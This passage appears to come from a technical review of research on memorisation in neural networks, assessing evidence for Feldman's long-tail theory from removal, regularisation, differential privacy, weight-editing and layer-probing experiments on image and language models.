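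This supports the view that blocking memorisation does the most harm where data are scarce. But the rare groups here are whole classes, and the penalty seems to have blocked more than the memorisation of single labels. Removing one picture from a class of 70 would often change little, so a network could keep most memorisation scores low and still learn the class.

The NeurIPS meta-review called the original paper "suggestive, but not definitive" on the long-tail hypothesis. That still seems fair for the image experiments, which show that some memorised examples are useful and that they mostly help the networks classify similar test pictures. The experiments were always unlikely to show that memorisation is necessary, partly because the networks were much weaker than the best available at the time. Feldman and Zhang lacked the resources to train thousands of stronger ones.

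### Text classifiers

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three text tasks: classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and assigning questions and answers to one of ten topics (Yahoo! Answers). The training sets had between 6,920 and 10,000 examples. They used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only its last two layers and the classifier on top.

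They estimated memorisation without retraining, using an influence function computed from a single trained model for each task. As a check, they also applied the method to 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Removing the pictures with the highest scores again lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

SST-2 labels the sentiment of individual phrases, so Zheng and Jiang could measure how typical a sentence is. This measure is more objective than Feldman and Zhang's inspection by eye. On average, 23% of the phrases in a negative sentence were positive. The share was 36% among the most memorised tenth of negative sentences and 15% among the least memorised tenth. Positive sentences showed the reverse pattern, with 74% positive phrases in the most memorised tenth and 95% in the least memorised.

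On all three tasks, removing the most memorised examples lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random. On SST-2, removing the top 30% lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. On the test set of 1,821 sentences, these drops amount to about 26 and 13 additional mistakes, averaged over five training runs. Both drops are smaller than those from removing a similar share of ImageNet. This may be because the pretrained model already had much of the information it needed, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

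Zheng and Jiang conclude that they validated the long-tail theory on the three datasets. This overstates their result, because the removal test can't distinguish rare examples from hard ones. The most memorised SST-2 sentences tend to praise one aspect of a film but condemn the film as a whole. When Zheng and Jiang traced the memorisation scores to individual words, the words with the highest scores often pointed to the wrong class, such as "tremendous promise" in a negative review. Such sentences are hard to classify, but mixed reviews may not be rare.

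Some of the SNLI examples fit the theory better. One highly memorised example requires the model to treat an iPod as an MP3 player, a pair that appears only once in the training data. If a test example required the same inference, this training example might well be the one that helped. Zheng and Jiang did not search for such pairs of training and test examples, so their study lacks the most specific evidence that Feldman and Zhang had for images.

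### Language models

*Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* searched for such pairs in 2021. It used about two million documents each from collections of news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each collection, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. They measured accuracy as the share of a document's tokens that a model predicted correctly.

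In all three collections, accuracy was about 16 to 17 points higher on training documents than on new ones. By the argument for Feldman's lemma, this means the average memorisation score was about 0.16 or 0.17. Unusual text, such as tables, passages in capital letters and documents in several languages, had the highest scores. News reports about specific events came next. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39.

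The pairs with the highest influence were almost identical texts. In the strongest example the paper prints, the training and test documents were the same article at two versions of one web address. Training on the first copy raised accuracy on the test copy by 0.378, exactly as much as it raised accuracy on the training copy itself. A lightly edited copy of a report about Pope Benedict had an influence of 0.121. Reports of the same event in less similar wording had even less influence, at 0.067 for an ice hockey match and 0.036 for a recall of turkey meat. The near-duplicate objection is therefore stronger for these language models than for the image classifiers, since influence was small when the texts differed substantially.

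The paper also plots each training document's memorisation score against its largest influence on any test document. Documents with low scores had little influence. Influence generally rose with the score but dropped sharply above 0.4. The paper's explanation is that many of these high-scoring documents are low-quality text, which a model can learn only by memorising and which contains nothing useful for other documents. Others may contain useful information that didn't apply to any test document. Both explanations match those given above for the memorised pictures that appear in no pair.

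However, these results provide little evidence about whether memorisation is necessary for accuracy. Training ran for 60 passes through the data, and accuracy on new documents began to fall after about five. Memorisation kept growing after that, so much of the memorisation the study measured arose while further training was making predictions on new text worse. Large language models are usually trained for far fewer passes.

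*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) measured memorisation in Pythia, a family of language models with up to 12 billion parameters, without retraining them. Its method compares the change in a model's predictions on text it has just been trained on with the change over the same period on text it hasn't been trained on yet. Larger models memorised more strongly and for longer, and the pattern in a model with 410 million parameters was a good predictor of the pattern in the largest. The method estimates how training on a text changes the model's predictions for that same text, so it can't show whether memorising the text improved predictions for other texts.

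## Experiments that reduce memorisation and measure accuracy

One way to test Feldman's theorem is to keep every training example and change the training so that the network memorises less. This is a closer test than removing rare examples. If test accuracy falls, memorisation may have been helping that network on that dataset.

Any change meant to reduce memorisation has side effects, and it may not reduce label memorisation at all. The gap between training and test accuracy gives a rough check, because it equals the average memorisation score. In some of the best-known experiments, that gap stayed wide or grew.

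### Limiting how well networks fit random labels

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether regularisation can limit memorisation without lowering accuracy. They trained a separate small image network on CIFAR-10 for each combination of labels (true or random), regularisation method and strength. The six methods included weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random noise in the input, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

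Arpit and colleagues found that several regularisation methods made networks much worse at fitting random labels but hardly changed their best accuracy on new pictures with true labels. Dropout worked best, especially when combined with training on pictures altered to cause errors. They concluded that regularisation can hinder memorisation and still let a network learn from real data, which looks like evidence against the long-tail theory.

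Feldman replied that with almost every regularisation method, training accuracy on the true labels was still near 100%, while test accuracy was at most 78%. The average memorisation score was therefore at least about 0.2. Regularisation had limited how well the networks could fit random labels, but they still memorised many of the true ones.

A regulariser that severely limits memorisation of random labels may have no effect on real data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose it cuts training accuracy on 50,000 random labels to 40%. Guessing among ten classes gives 10%, so the network has learned about a third of the labels, or some 17,000. On the true labels, a gap of 22 points between training and test accuracy means that the memorisation scores add up to only about 11,000, which is within that limit.

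Only two methods kept networks from fitting nearly all the true labels, holding training accuracy to around 97%. Both corrupted the input, one by masking parts of it and the other by adding noise. They were also the only two for which test accuracy clearly fell along with the ability to fit random labels. Feldman counts this as evidence for his view, but the evidence is weak because corrupting a picture also hides details that a network needs to recognise it, whether or not the network memorises anything.

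### A penalty on identifying single pictures

Becker and colleagues measure the fitting of random labels and accuracy in the same network, whereas Arpit and colleagues measured them in separate sets of networks. Becker and colleagues give each training picture a class label and a random label that stays fixed throughout training. For ImageNet they use 100,000 random labels, so about 13 pictures share each one. A small extra output layer, the random-label head, learns to predict the random label from the network's final representation. Training this head doesn't alter the rest of the network.

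A random label has nothing to do with what a picture shows, so the head can predict it only if the representation distinguishes that picture from most others. In an ordinary vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

The head can also serve as a regulariser, if the rest of the network receives a penalty whenever the head succeeds. Let $p$ be the probability that the head gives to the correct random label. The obvious penalty is the head's own training loss with its sign reversed, which is $\log p$. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, found that this makes training unstable. The penalty has no minimum, and its gradient with respect to the head's score for the correct label is $1-p$, which is largest when the label is already unreadable. The 2026 version uses

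$$L_{\mathrm{reg}} = -\log(1-p),$$

which has its minimum of zero at $p=0$. The corresponding gradient is $p$, so the pressure fades as the label becomes unreadable. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign. Minimising that expression would make random labels *easier* to read. Since random-label accuracy fell to chance in the experiments, the printed sign is presumably a mistake.)

On ImageNet, the best penalty setting lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy to 68.5%, so label memorisation fell. With ten heads, each using its own set of random labels, test accuracy reached 69.2%.

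The extra loss might have helped for some unrelated reason, such as changing the scale of the activations. Becker and colleagues checked this by reshuffling the random labels in every pass through the data, which left nothing for the head to memorise. The extra loss then brought no gain, and at high strengths it lowered test accuracy. This control makes it likely that the original gain came from removing information about individual pictures.

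However, the improved network still memorised a good deal. In Becker and colleagues' plots, training accuracy stays at roughly 80% or more, so the average memorisation score was still at least about 0.11. Some information about individual pictures also survived. When they froze a penalised network and trained a new head on it, the head recovered 14.65% of the random labels, far below 70% but far above the 0.001% expected from guessing.

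The penalty on the final layer also made random labels easier to read from some earlier layers. Penalising all twelve layers at once made the labels hard to read from every layer's output, but didn't improve test accuracy. This suggests that the accuracy gain from the final-layer penalty didn't depend simply on how much information about individual pictures it removed. If it had, penalising all twelve layers should have helped at least as much.

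### Why the gap widened on CIFAR-100

The same penalty had a different effect on CIFAR-100. Random-label accuracy again fell to chance, but training accuracy never dropped below 99.9%, and test accuracy fell even when the penalty was weak. Becker and colleagues found this pattern in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, so the dataset seems to matter more than the architecture. They interpret this as evidence that memorisation helps when training data are scarce.

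By Feldman's definition, though, the penalised networks memorised more. Their training accuracy hardly changed, but their test accuracy fell. The average memorisation score is roughly the gap between the two, so it rose by about 0.01 for each percentage point of test accuracy lost. The experiment therefore can't show that reducing label memorisation lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100.

Being able to read random labels from a representation is different from having memorised class labels. If a network represented every bird by one point and every fish by another, no head could tell two birds apart, so the random labels would be unreadable. But the owl seen from behind would still have a memorisation score of 1 if it landed on the bird point only when it was in the training set. Conversely, a representation may identify the exact photograph of the robin on a lawn, even though that photograph's memorisation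 score is zero because networks label it correctly without training on it.

Becker and colleagues' own measurements support this. Across the CIFAR-100 training pictures, random-label accuracy and the memorisation score had a correlation of only 0.08. Noise is unlikely to explain the low correlation, since repeated estimates of a picture's random-label accuracy correlated at about 0.9.

The penalty may have weakened subpopulation coupling, so that the networks still fitted the training owl's label but the fit carried over less well to new owls. This would explain how test accuracy can fall while training accuracy stays the same. To recognise a new owl by its resemblance to a stored one, a network needs to keep some of the details that distinguish the stored owl from other birds, and those details also help the head identify that owl.

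A further test on near-duplicates fits this account. Becker and colleagues found that the penalty reduced accuracy less on Barz and Denzler's version of the test set, which replaces test pictures that nearly duplicate training pictures with new ones. Part of the accuracy lost on the ordinary test set therefore came from pictures with a near-copy in the training data. If a network fits the training copy but mislabels the test copy, its coupling is poor even for pictures that are almost the same.

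Becker and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which a network without picture-specific features has to use whatever the training pictures of a class have in common. In a small dataset, some of those common features are accidental and don't appear in new pictures. Both mechanisms could operate at once. Either way, the result supports the claim that predictions on rare pictures depend on details of particular training examples, but it doesn't test whether the network also has to fit those examples' labels.

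### Small datasets and rare classes

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of data scarcity by training the same transformer on between 5% and 100% of ImageNet. Random labels were easier to read from networks trained on less data, but the penalty raised test accuracy only when they kept most of the data. They also tried the penalty on Yahoo! Answers with a pretrained language model and found no gain in accuracy.

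On ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with some very small classes, a strong penalty kept the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images, as the long-tail theory predicts.

The design of the head could also explain the result. Suppose a representation reveals only a picture's class. The head can then predict the random label correctly about 1.4% of the time in a class with 70 pictures (one time in 70), but only about 0.08% of the time in a class with 1,200. The penalty's gradient is proportional to this probability, so it suppresses class information about 17 times more strongly in the small class. A network could therefore fail to learn a small class because the penalty suppresses the features that identify it, even if memorising single pictures was never important.

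Becker and Risse's earlier design largely avoided this conflict. It used a separate head for each class and chose the head using the image's true class, so the heads didn't need to decode the class from the representation. This design also made random labels harder to decode on CIFAR-100, without improving test accuracy. It scales poorly to datasets with many classes, and the 2026 version uses a single head.

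The same problem affects the experiment with less data, since 5% of ImageNet is only about 64 pictures per class. The penalty on ImageNet-LT was also ten times as strong as the best setting on full ImageNet. A more convincing test would use separate heads and a weaker penalty, and would estimate memorisation scores for the rare classes directly. The ImageNet-LT result shows that this penalty harms rare classes, but not that it does so by reducing label memorisation.

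### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits memorisation by a mathematical guarantee. A training algorithm is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ give stronger privacy. (Practical versions usually also allow a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, which the calculation here ignores.)

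The guarantee translates directly into a limit on the memorisation score. Let $q$ be the probability that a network labels an example correctly when trained without it, and $a$ the probability when trained with it. Applying the guarantee to correct answers and to wrong ones gives

$$a \;\le\; \min\big(e^{\varepsilon} q,\; 1 - e^{-\varepsilon}(1-q)\big).$$

The table shows the highest possible value of $a$ for a label that can be predicted correctly from the other data 10% of the time, and for one that can be predicted 80% of the time.

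| $\varepsilon$ | Highest $a$ when $q$ = 10% | Highest $a$ when $q$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 88% |
| 1 | 27% | 93% |
| 2 | 74% | 97% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.99% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, a network must mislabel an unpredictable singleton at least 73% of the time. In the Zipf example with 50,000 points, the singletons have a total frequency of about 8%, so this lowers accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the guarantee allows almost complete memorisation of a label. High accuracy at that level would therefore be weak evidence about whether memorisation is necessary, unless someone also measured how much the network had memorised.

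The privacy guarantee is weaker for groups of examples. For ten similar examples together, the factor is $e^{10\varepsilon}$, so a network trained with differential privacy can still learn common subpopulations. The accuracy losses should therefore fall mainly on rare subpopulations.

Early experiments broadly agree. Feldman cites 2017 results from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, whose privately trained models reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. He notes that private training leaves a very small generalisation gap, so label memorisation was low. He also discusses a 2019 study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that the pictures private models get wrong are mostly atypical examples or outliers.

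But besides limiting memorisation, private training adds random noise, which can make common patterns harder to learn. This seems to have mattered on MNIST, where private training lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, or about 120 of the 10,000 test pictures. Feldman and Zhang found only 33 MNIST test pictures that depended markedly on a memorised training example. The two results come from different networks, and Feldman and Zhang's search missed weaker influences and pictures that rely on several training examples. Even so, lost memorisation of single labels probably doesn't account for the whole drop.

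Pretrained features could make good accuracy possible with very little memorisation of the *private* examples, as the last column of the table shows. If features learned from public data already make a label 80% predictable, a network trained privately at $\varepsilon = 1$ can label the example correctly up to 93% of the time with a memorisation score of at most 0.13. But the network may have memorised rare examples during the public pretraining, which the privacy guarantee doesn't cover.

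Model compression, which shrinks a trained network by removing or simplifying its weights, may also limit memorisation. Feldman cites findings that compression and private training can reduce accuracy more for rare subgroups than for common ones, which his theory would explain. But compression also reduces a network's overall capacity. If rare subgroups are harder to classify, this could lower their accuracy more even if memorisation played no part.

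### Removing weight components after training

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the weights of trained networks, whereas private training and penalties change how a network learns. They chose the parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction.

For a single memorised example, the loss tends to curve sharply in certain directions. Those directions differ between examples, so their average curvature over the dataset is low. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for one memorised example and 0 for the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.1. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorised content and leave the structure that many examples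 share.

In practice, Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature from two sets of statistics for each weight matrix $W$: how its inputs vary together, and how the gradients at its output vary together. Each set gives a list of directions, $v_j$ for inputs and $u_i$ for outputs, with strengths $a_j$ and $g_i$. They rewrite the matrix as

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j,$$

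and estimate the curvature of each component as $g_i a_j$. They keep the components with the largest products until these make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. The method doesn't require a list of the memorised examples.

In tests on OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data, a passage counted as memorised if the model, given 64 tokens of it, reproduced the next 48. At one layer, memorised passages activated the flattest half of the directions about 23% more strongly than other text did. Removing flat components suppressed recitation of the targeted passages about as well as an earlier method that needs examples of what to remove. Compared with that method, it suppressed far more of the memorised text that neither had targeted and left the model better at predicting ordinary text.

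The edit consistently worsened arithmetic and fact recall. Performance held up, and in some cases improved, on logical reasoning and on factual questions whose answers were in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and fact recall depend on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model memorised the particular questions. In support, they found that the edit did more harm to tasks that relied more heavily on the removed components.

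This is evidence that removing memorised text from a trained model can damage its answers to other questions. It is only limited evidence about Feldman's claim, because the study measures verbatim recall and not memorisation scores. A model can lose a widely repeated fact without losing anything it memorised from a single rare example. Editing a model after training also leaves in place any features the model developed with the help of memorised examples, so even if the edit had harmed no ability, the model might still have needed to memorise during training.

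### When memorising lowers accuracy

Wrong labels are the clearest case in which less memorisation means higher accuracy. When Becker and colleagues randomised between 10% and 40% of the ImageNet labels, their penalty raised test accuracy substantially. With 10% randomised, it reduced the network's fit to the wrong labels while training accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Ordinary regularisers such as weight decay produced similar gains. In 2017, Arpit and colleagues had found that when networks were trained on partly random labels, accuracy on new pictures peaked before the networks had fitted the random labels, then fell as they did.

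These results are consistent with the long-tail theory. ImageNet has nearly 1,300 training pictures per class, so most pictures with randomised labels probably come from well-populated groups. Feldman accepts that memorising a wrong label in such groups can do harm. The experiments don't show what happens to wrongly labelled singletons.

Memorisation might also do harm when every label is correct. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue that its effect depends on the quality of the data and on how training proceeds. According to Becker and colleagues, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* describes this effect in terms of the rate of example-specific features. On this account, a network fails to capture the underlying distribution if the rate is too high, and learns overly complex representations and overfits badly if it is too low.

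Memorising correct labels could keep a network from learning features that generalise. Suppose that nearly every photograph of a heron in the training set includes water. A network could learn to recognise the water and memorise the few herons on dry land. It would then fit every label, and the training loss would do almost nothing to make it learn the shape of the bird. The network would often fail on new photographs of herons away from water. If it had been unable to memorise the exceptions, its errors on them might have led it to learn the shape.

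Feldman's proof doesn't rule this out, because in his model, which has no features, fitting one label never affects the others. How a real network fits a few exceptions can affect what it learns about the rest of the data.

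## How memorised examples appear in internal representations

The experiments described so far measure which labels a network gets right. A network also represents each picture as a vector of activations at every layer. If memorised pictures had distinctive representations, researchers could identify them without retraining thousands of networks. The evidence suggests this is unlikely to work for the final representation, and researchers disagree about whether it works for earlier layers.

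### Retraining only the last layer

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang tried to reduce the computation needed for their estimates by retraining only part of the network. They trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, on all of CIFAR-100 and saved the output of its penultimate layer for every picture. They then froze these representations and trained 4,000 linear classifiers on them, each from a random start and on a random 70% of the training pictures. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks. If networks memorise labels mainly in the last layer, the linear classifiers should give much the same estimates as full retraining. The last layer has more than 200,000 weights, so it seemed to have enough capacity to memorise the labels.

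| What was trained | Training pictures | Test accuracy | Memorisation scores above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | All | 75.9% | – |
| Whole network | Random 70% | 72.3% | 18,099 |
| Linear classifier on frozen representations | Random 70% | 75.8% | 38 |

With the frozen representations, almost all the estimated memorisation disappeared. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most of it happens before the last layer. On their reading, earlier layers move the memorised pictures close to other members of their classes, so a linear classifier labels them correctly whether or not it trains on them. But the result shows only that these pictures fall on the right side of a boundary that other pictures determine, which they could do without being especially close to others in their class.

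Pictures were "left out" only when training the last layer. The frozen layers had already trained on every picture and its label, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the other pictures alone would have predicted the label. The linear classifiers trained on 70% of the pictures but matched the accuracy of the network trained on all of them, and they beat whole networks trained on 70% by 3.5 percentage points. This suggests that the frozen layers had already learned a lot from the pictures left out.

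The link between the average memorisation score and the generalisation gap fails for the same reason. If the linear classifiers fit nearly all their training labels, as the full network does, their gap is about 24 points. By the lemma, their average memorisation score would then be about 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with only 38 scores above 0.25. The lemma's proof treats a left-out picture as a new test picture, but here the left-out pictures had already helped to train the representation.

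A tidy cluster of birds in the final representation therefore doesn't show that their labels were predictable from one another. The picture of an owl from behind may be in the cluster only because the network trained on it, and on CIFAR-100 such clusters can include thousands of pictures whose labels the network had to memorise. Test pictures are a better guide, and about 24% of them fall on the wrong side of a boundary. Finding out whether the other birds predict the owl's label requires training the whole network without the owl picture and then checking where it places that picture.

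The linear classifiers produced 457 pairs in which a training picture had an influence of at least 0.15 on a test picture. Unlike the pairs from full retraining, most of these pairs had no visual similarity. This is probably because a training picture can no longer change the features and can only shift the boundary slightly, which would affect test pictures near the boundary whatever they look like. If so, the influence between similar pictures, which supports the long-tail theory, works mainly through the features.

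### Reading random labels from each layer

In 2026, Becker and colleagues examined the earlier layers, which the last-layer experiment doesn't cover. They used their random-label heads, small output layers trained to predict a fixed random label for each training picture, and attached one after each of the 12 blocks of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The head after the first block predicted almost none of the labels correctly. Accuracy rose with depth and reached about 70% at the final representation.

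The figures measure how far the layers have rearranged the information that identifies a picture into a form that a linear head can use. No layer can add information about the input, so any identifying information in the final representation must also be present in the earlier ones. The low figure at the start therefore doesn't mean that the first block has lost the details that distinguish one picture from another.

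Becker and colleagues tested whether the head itself could explain these measurements. With 100,000 possible labels, the head has tens of millions of weights, so it might do the memorising on its own. It might also perform badly early in training because it hasn't trained for long. They therefore froze the network after each epoch (one pass through the data) and trained a new head from scratch on each frozen copy. The new heads also had low accuracy on the early copies, and on a network with random weights the head couldn't fit the labels at all. This rules out both explanations. The head relies on information that the network acquires through training, starting slightly before training and test accuracy diverge at around epoch 20.

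The control does not rule out that the final representation identifies the training pictures because its features are rich enough to tell almost any two photographs apart, rather than because the network has memorised them. One could test this by training a head on randomly labelled pictures that the network had never trained on. If that head did equally well, the 70% would reflect rich features rather than memorisation.

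Random-label accuracy is also a poor indicator of label memorisation, because it correlates only weakly with memorisation scores on CIFAR-100. Across that dataset's pictures, random-label accuracy follows a bell curve, whereas memorisation scores cluster at the two ends of their range. Random-label accuracy also doesn't always rise with depth. In a pretrained language model that Becker and colleagues trained to classify questions and answers by topic, it peaked at the seventh of 12 layers and then fell.

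### Where a wrong label becomes readable

Two studies from 2021 looked for the layer at which a network starts to treat a mislabelled picture as a member of its assigned class. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, gave random labels to some of the training pictures and trained several image networks until they had fitted most or all of them. They report mainly on VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights, trained on CIFAR-100.

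They treated the representations of one class at one layer as a cloud of points and measured how easily a flat boundary can separate such clouds. The *manifold capacity* is the largest number of classes per dimension at which a flat boundary can still separate most random assignments of the classes to two sides. Capacity is higher if the clouds are small, have few dimensions and lie in different directions. With 50 pictures per class, the minimum is 0.04. Capacity is this low if pictures with the same label have nothing in common, because a boundary can separate about two unrelated points per dimension, and 2/50 is 0.04.

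Stephenson and colleagues computed this twice for the mislabelled pictures, grouping them once by random label and once by true class. At peak test accuracy, the true classes were easier to separate in deeper layers, even though the network had received only random labels for these pictures. The separability of the random-label groups stayed near the minimum in every layer. By the end of training, the deep layers had changed abruptly, making the random labels easy to separate and the true classes hard to separate again. The early layers had hardly changed and still grouped the mislabelled pictures by what they showed.

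To test whether the deep layers caused the drop in test accuracy, Stephenson and colleagues reset the final network's layers, one at a time, to their weights from an earlier epoch. Resetting only the last convolutional layer restored test accuracy to more than 90% of its peak during training.

They also explain why the network ignores random labels at first. The part of the last layer's gradient that depends on the labels is

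$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{dep}}}{\partial w_{\alpha\beta}} = -\Big\langle P(\alpha\mid x)\,\big(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta\big)\Big\rangle ,$$

where $w_{\alpha\beta}$ connects feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$, $P(\alpha\mid x)$ is 1 if picture $x$ has label $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the feature's value for that picture, $\bar\phi_\beta$ is its average, and the angle brackets average over the training set. If pictures labelled "bird" tend to have more of a feature than other pictures do, their contributions add up. If the labels are random, the contributions cancel. The features start to serve the random labels only later, once the network has fitted the common patterns.

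Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found a similar sequence with a simpler probe. At each layer, they took a vote among the 30 training pictures whose representations were closest to that of a given picture. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. To test the measure, they randomised 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10. For many mislabelled pictures, the vote first favoured the original class and switched to the random label only in the later layers. During training, too, the network assigned many of these pictures to their original class before it learned the random label.

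Both studies support the summary that early layers generalise and later layers memorise. But they measure where a label becomes readable from the activations, not which weights the network needs to recognise a particular example. If a cat is mislabelled as a dog, the wrong label has to become readable somewhere before the output, and there is no reason for early layers to group the cat with dogs.

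### Which layers and neurons a wrong label depends on

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested the weights directly and came to the opposite conclusion about the last layers. They trained two residual networks and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN with 10% of the labels changed to wrong ones. Like Stephenson and colleagues, they reset single layers to earlier checkpoints, but they measured the effect on the mislabelled training pictures. Resetting the last layers reduced accuracy on these pictures only a little, even when the checkpoint came from before the network had learned the wrong labels. The layers that mattered varied with the architecture, and most of them also mattered for correctly labelled pictures.

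In a second test, they returned one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only correctly labelled pictures, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled pictures their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never trained on them. Those layers are therefore redundant, because the other layers hold enough information to recover the wrong labels. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang's result for the last layer and extends it to most of the others. A failure to recover the wrong labels would be less conclusive, because the retrained layer might have settled on a different solution.

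A third line of evidence is weaker than it looks. Maini and colleagues found that in every layer, the mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as all the other pictures together, and in nearly the opposite direction. They take this as a sign that wrong labels influence every layer and work against the learning of correct ones. However, once training starts to settle, the total gradient in each layer is small, so if the dataset is split into any two groups, their contributions must be nearly equal and opposite. In their results, the total was indeed much smaller than either contribution. The pattern would therefore appear no matter which layers stored the wrong labels.

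Maini and colleagues tested 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. For each picture, they switched off the most important neurons one by one (or whole channels, in convolutional layers) until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The neurons were scattered over many layers, and switching off those for a mislabelled picture harmed other predictions less than switching off those for a correctly labelled one.

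This could mean that each wrong label depends on a few dedicated neurons, or that the network's answers for mislabelled pictures are easier to change because most of what it has learned supports a different class. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions settled in later layers tend to have smaller margins, so a smaller disturbance should change them.

Maini and colleagues then designed a network with the separation built in. Some neurons are always active, and others are active only for particular training pictures. After training it on CIFAR-10, they switched off the picture-specific neurons. Accuracy fell from 99.3% to 3.1% on the mislabelled pictures and from 99.9% to 90.8% on the correctly labelled ones, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. On inspection, most of the supposedly correctly labelled pictures that the network then misclassified were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled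 in the original dataset.

The network did better after losing many of the rare examples, but this may not show that memorising them is unnecessary. Switching off those neurons also removed the effect of 5,000 deliberately wrong labels, which could account for the whole gain. The gain was also measured against the same network before the neurons were switched off, not against one trained in the usual way. A run without added label noise would test the long-tail theory more fairly.

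The dispute over the last layers is partly about what it means to say where a label is memorised. A label can become readable only near the output and still depend on picture-specific details that early layers pass on. The two experiments that reset layers are harder to reconcile, though they also differ in several ways. Stephenson and colleagues measured whether test accuracy recovered, while Maini and colleagues measured whether the network still predicted the wrong labels. Unlike VGG-16, residual networks and transformers also have connections that bypass each block, which may make single layers easier to replace. Probably no one layer stores memorised labels in every network.

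The kind of artificial example also matters. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with either 500 added images of pure noise or 10% wrong labels. For each layer, they kept only the part of the weights along the directions to which the network's output is most sensitive. The method resembles the weight editing Merullo and colleagues applied to language models, but uses exact rather than approximate sensitivities.

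In the first layer, about 45 directions were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while the network recognised fewer than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together, and no cut-off separated them. The noise images contributed mainly to the least sensitive directions of the first layer. Mislabelled pictures contributed in the same proportion as correctly labelled ones across the whole range, presumably because a mislabelled photograph is still an ordinary photograph. Mislabelled pictures were more clearly separated from correctly labelled ones when Bernstein and colleagues computed the sensitivities on correctly labelled pictures alone, which requires knowing in advance which labels are correct.

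### Wrong labels and rare examples

Most of these results come from experiments with wrong labels or noise, because researchers can add these at will and know that the network has to memorise them. The long-tail theory is about correctly labelled pictures from rare groups, and there are reasons to expect networks to represent these differently.

To memorise the label "dog" for a photograph of a cat, a network has to move the photograph's representation away from those of similar pictures, whereas memorising the correct label for the owl seen from behind moves its representation towards the rest of its class. Nguyen and colleagues (2023), as described in a survey by Wei and colleagues, define memorisation using the sum of the distances between the final representations of mislabelled pictures and the average representation of new pictures from their true class. This makes sense for the cat,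 which ends up far from other cats. For a successfully memorised owl, the same distance would be small even though the network had memorised its label.

The gradient argument doesn't fully apply to the owl either. Gradients from randomly labelled examples cancel out early in training because the labels are unrelated to the features. The owl's label is correct, so its gradient should partly add to those of other birds unless it shares no features with them.

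Baldock and colleagues offer the clearest evidence of a difference. They trained 250 networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random 90% of the pictures, and compared each picture's average prediction depth when it was in the training set with its average when it was left out. The extreme combinations of these two averages among the bird pictures were as follows.

| Depth when left out | Depth when trained on | Typical pictures |
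|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which look like aeroplanes; also mislabelled pictures |
| High | Low | Ostriches |
| High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

A mislabelled picture and a rare bird both have a high depth in a network that trained on them. A network trained without them settles early on an answer for the mislabelled picture (usually the class it really shows), but reaches an answer for the rare bird only in the late layers, and that answer often changes from one training run to the next. As with the class clusters, the representations of the network that trained on both don't distinguish the two on their own. The table also doesn't separate wrong labels neatly from correct ones, since correctly labelled birds in flight behave like mislabelled pictures.

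The measure may exaggerate the depth of rare pictures. If the picture of an owl from behind is the only one of its kind, it can't have 30 close neighbours from its own group, so most of its neighbours can be birds only once the network has placed it among other kinds of bird. Baldock and colleagues report that the probes' overall accuracy depends little on the number of neighbours, but this may not hold for singletons, which have little effect on the overall figure.

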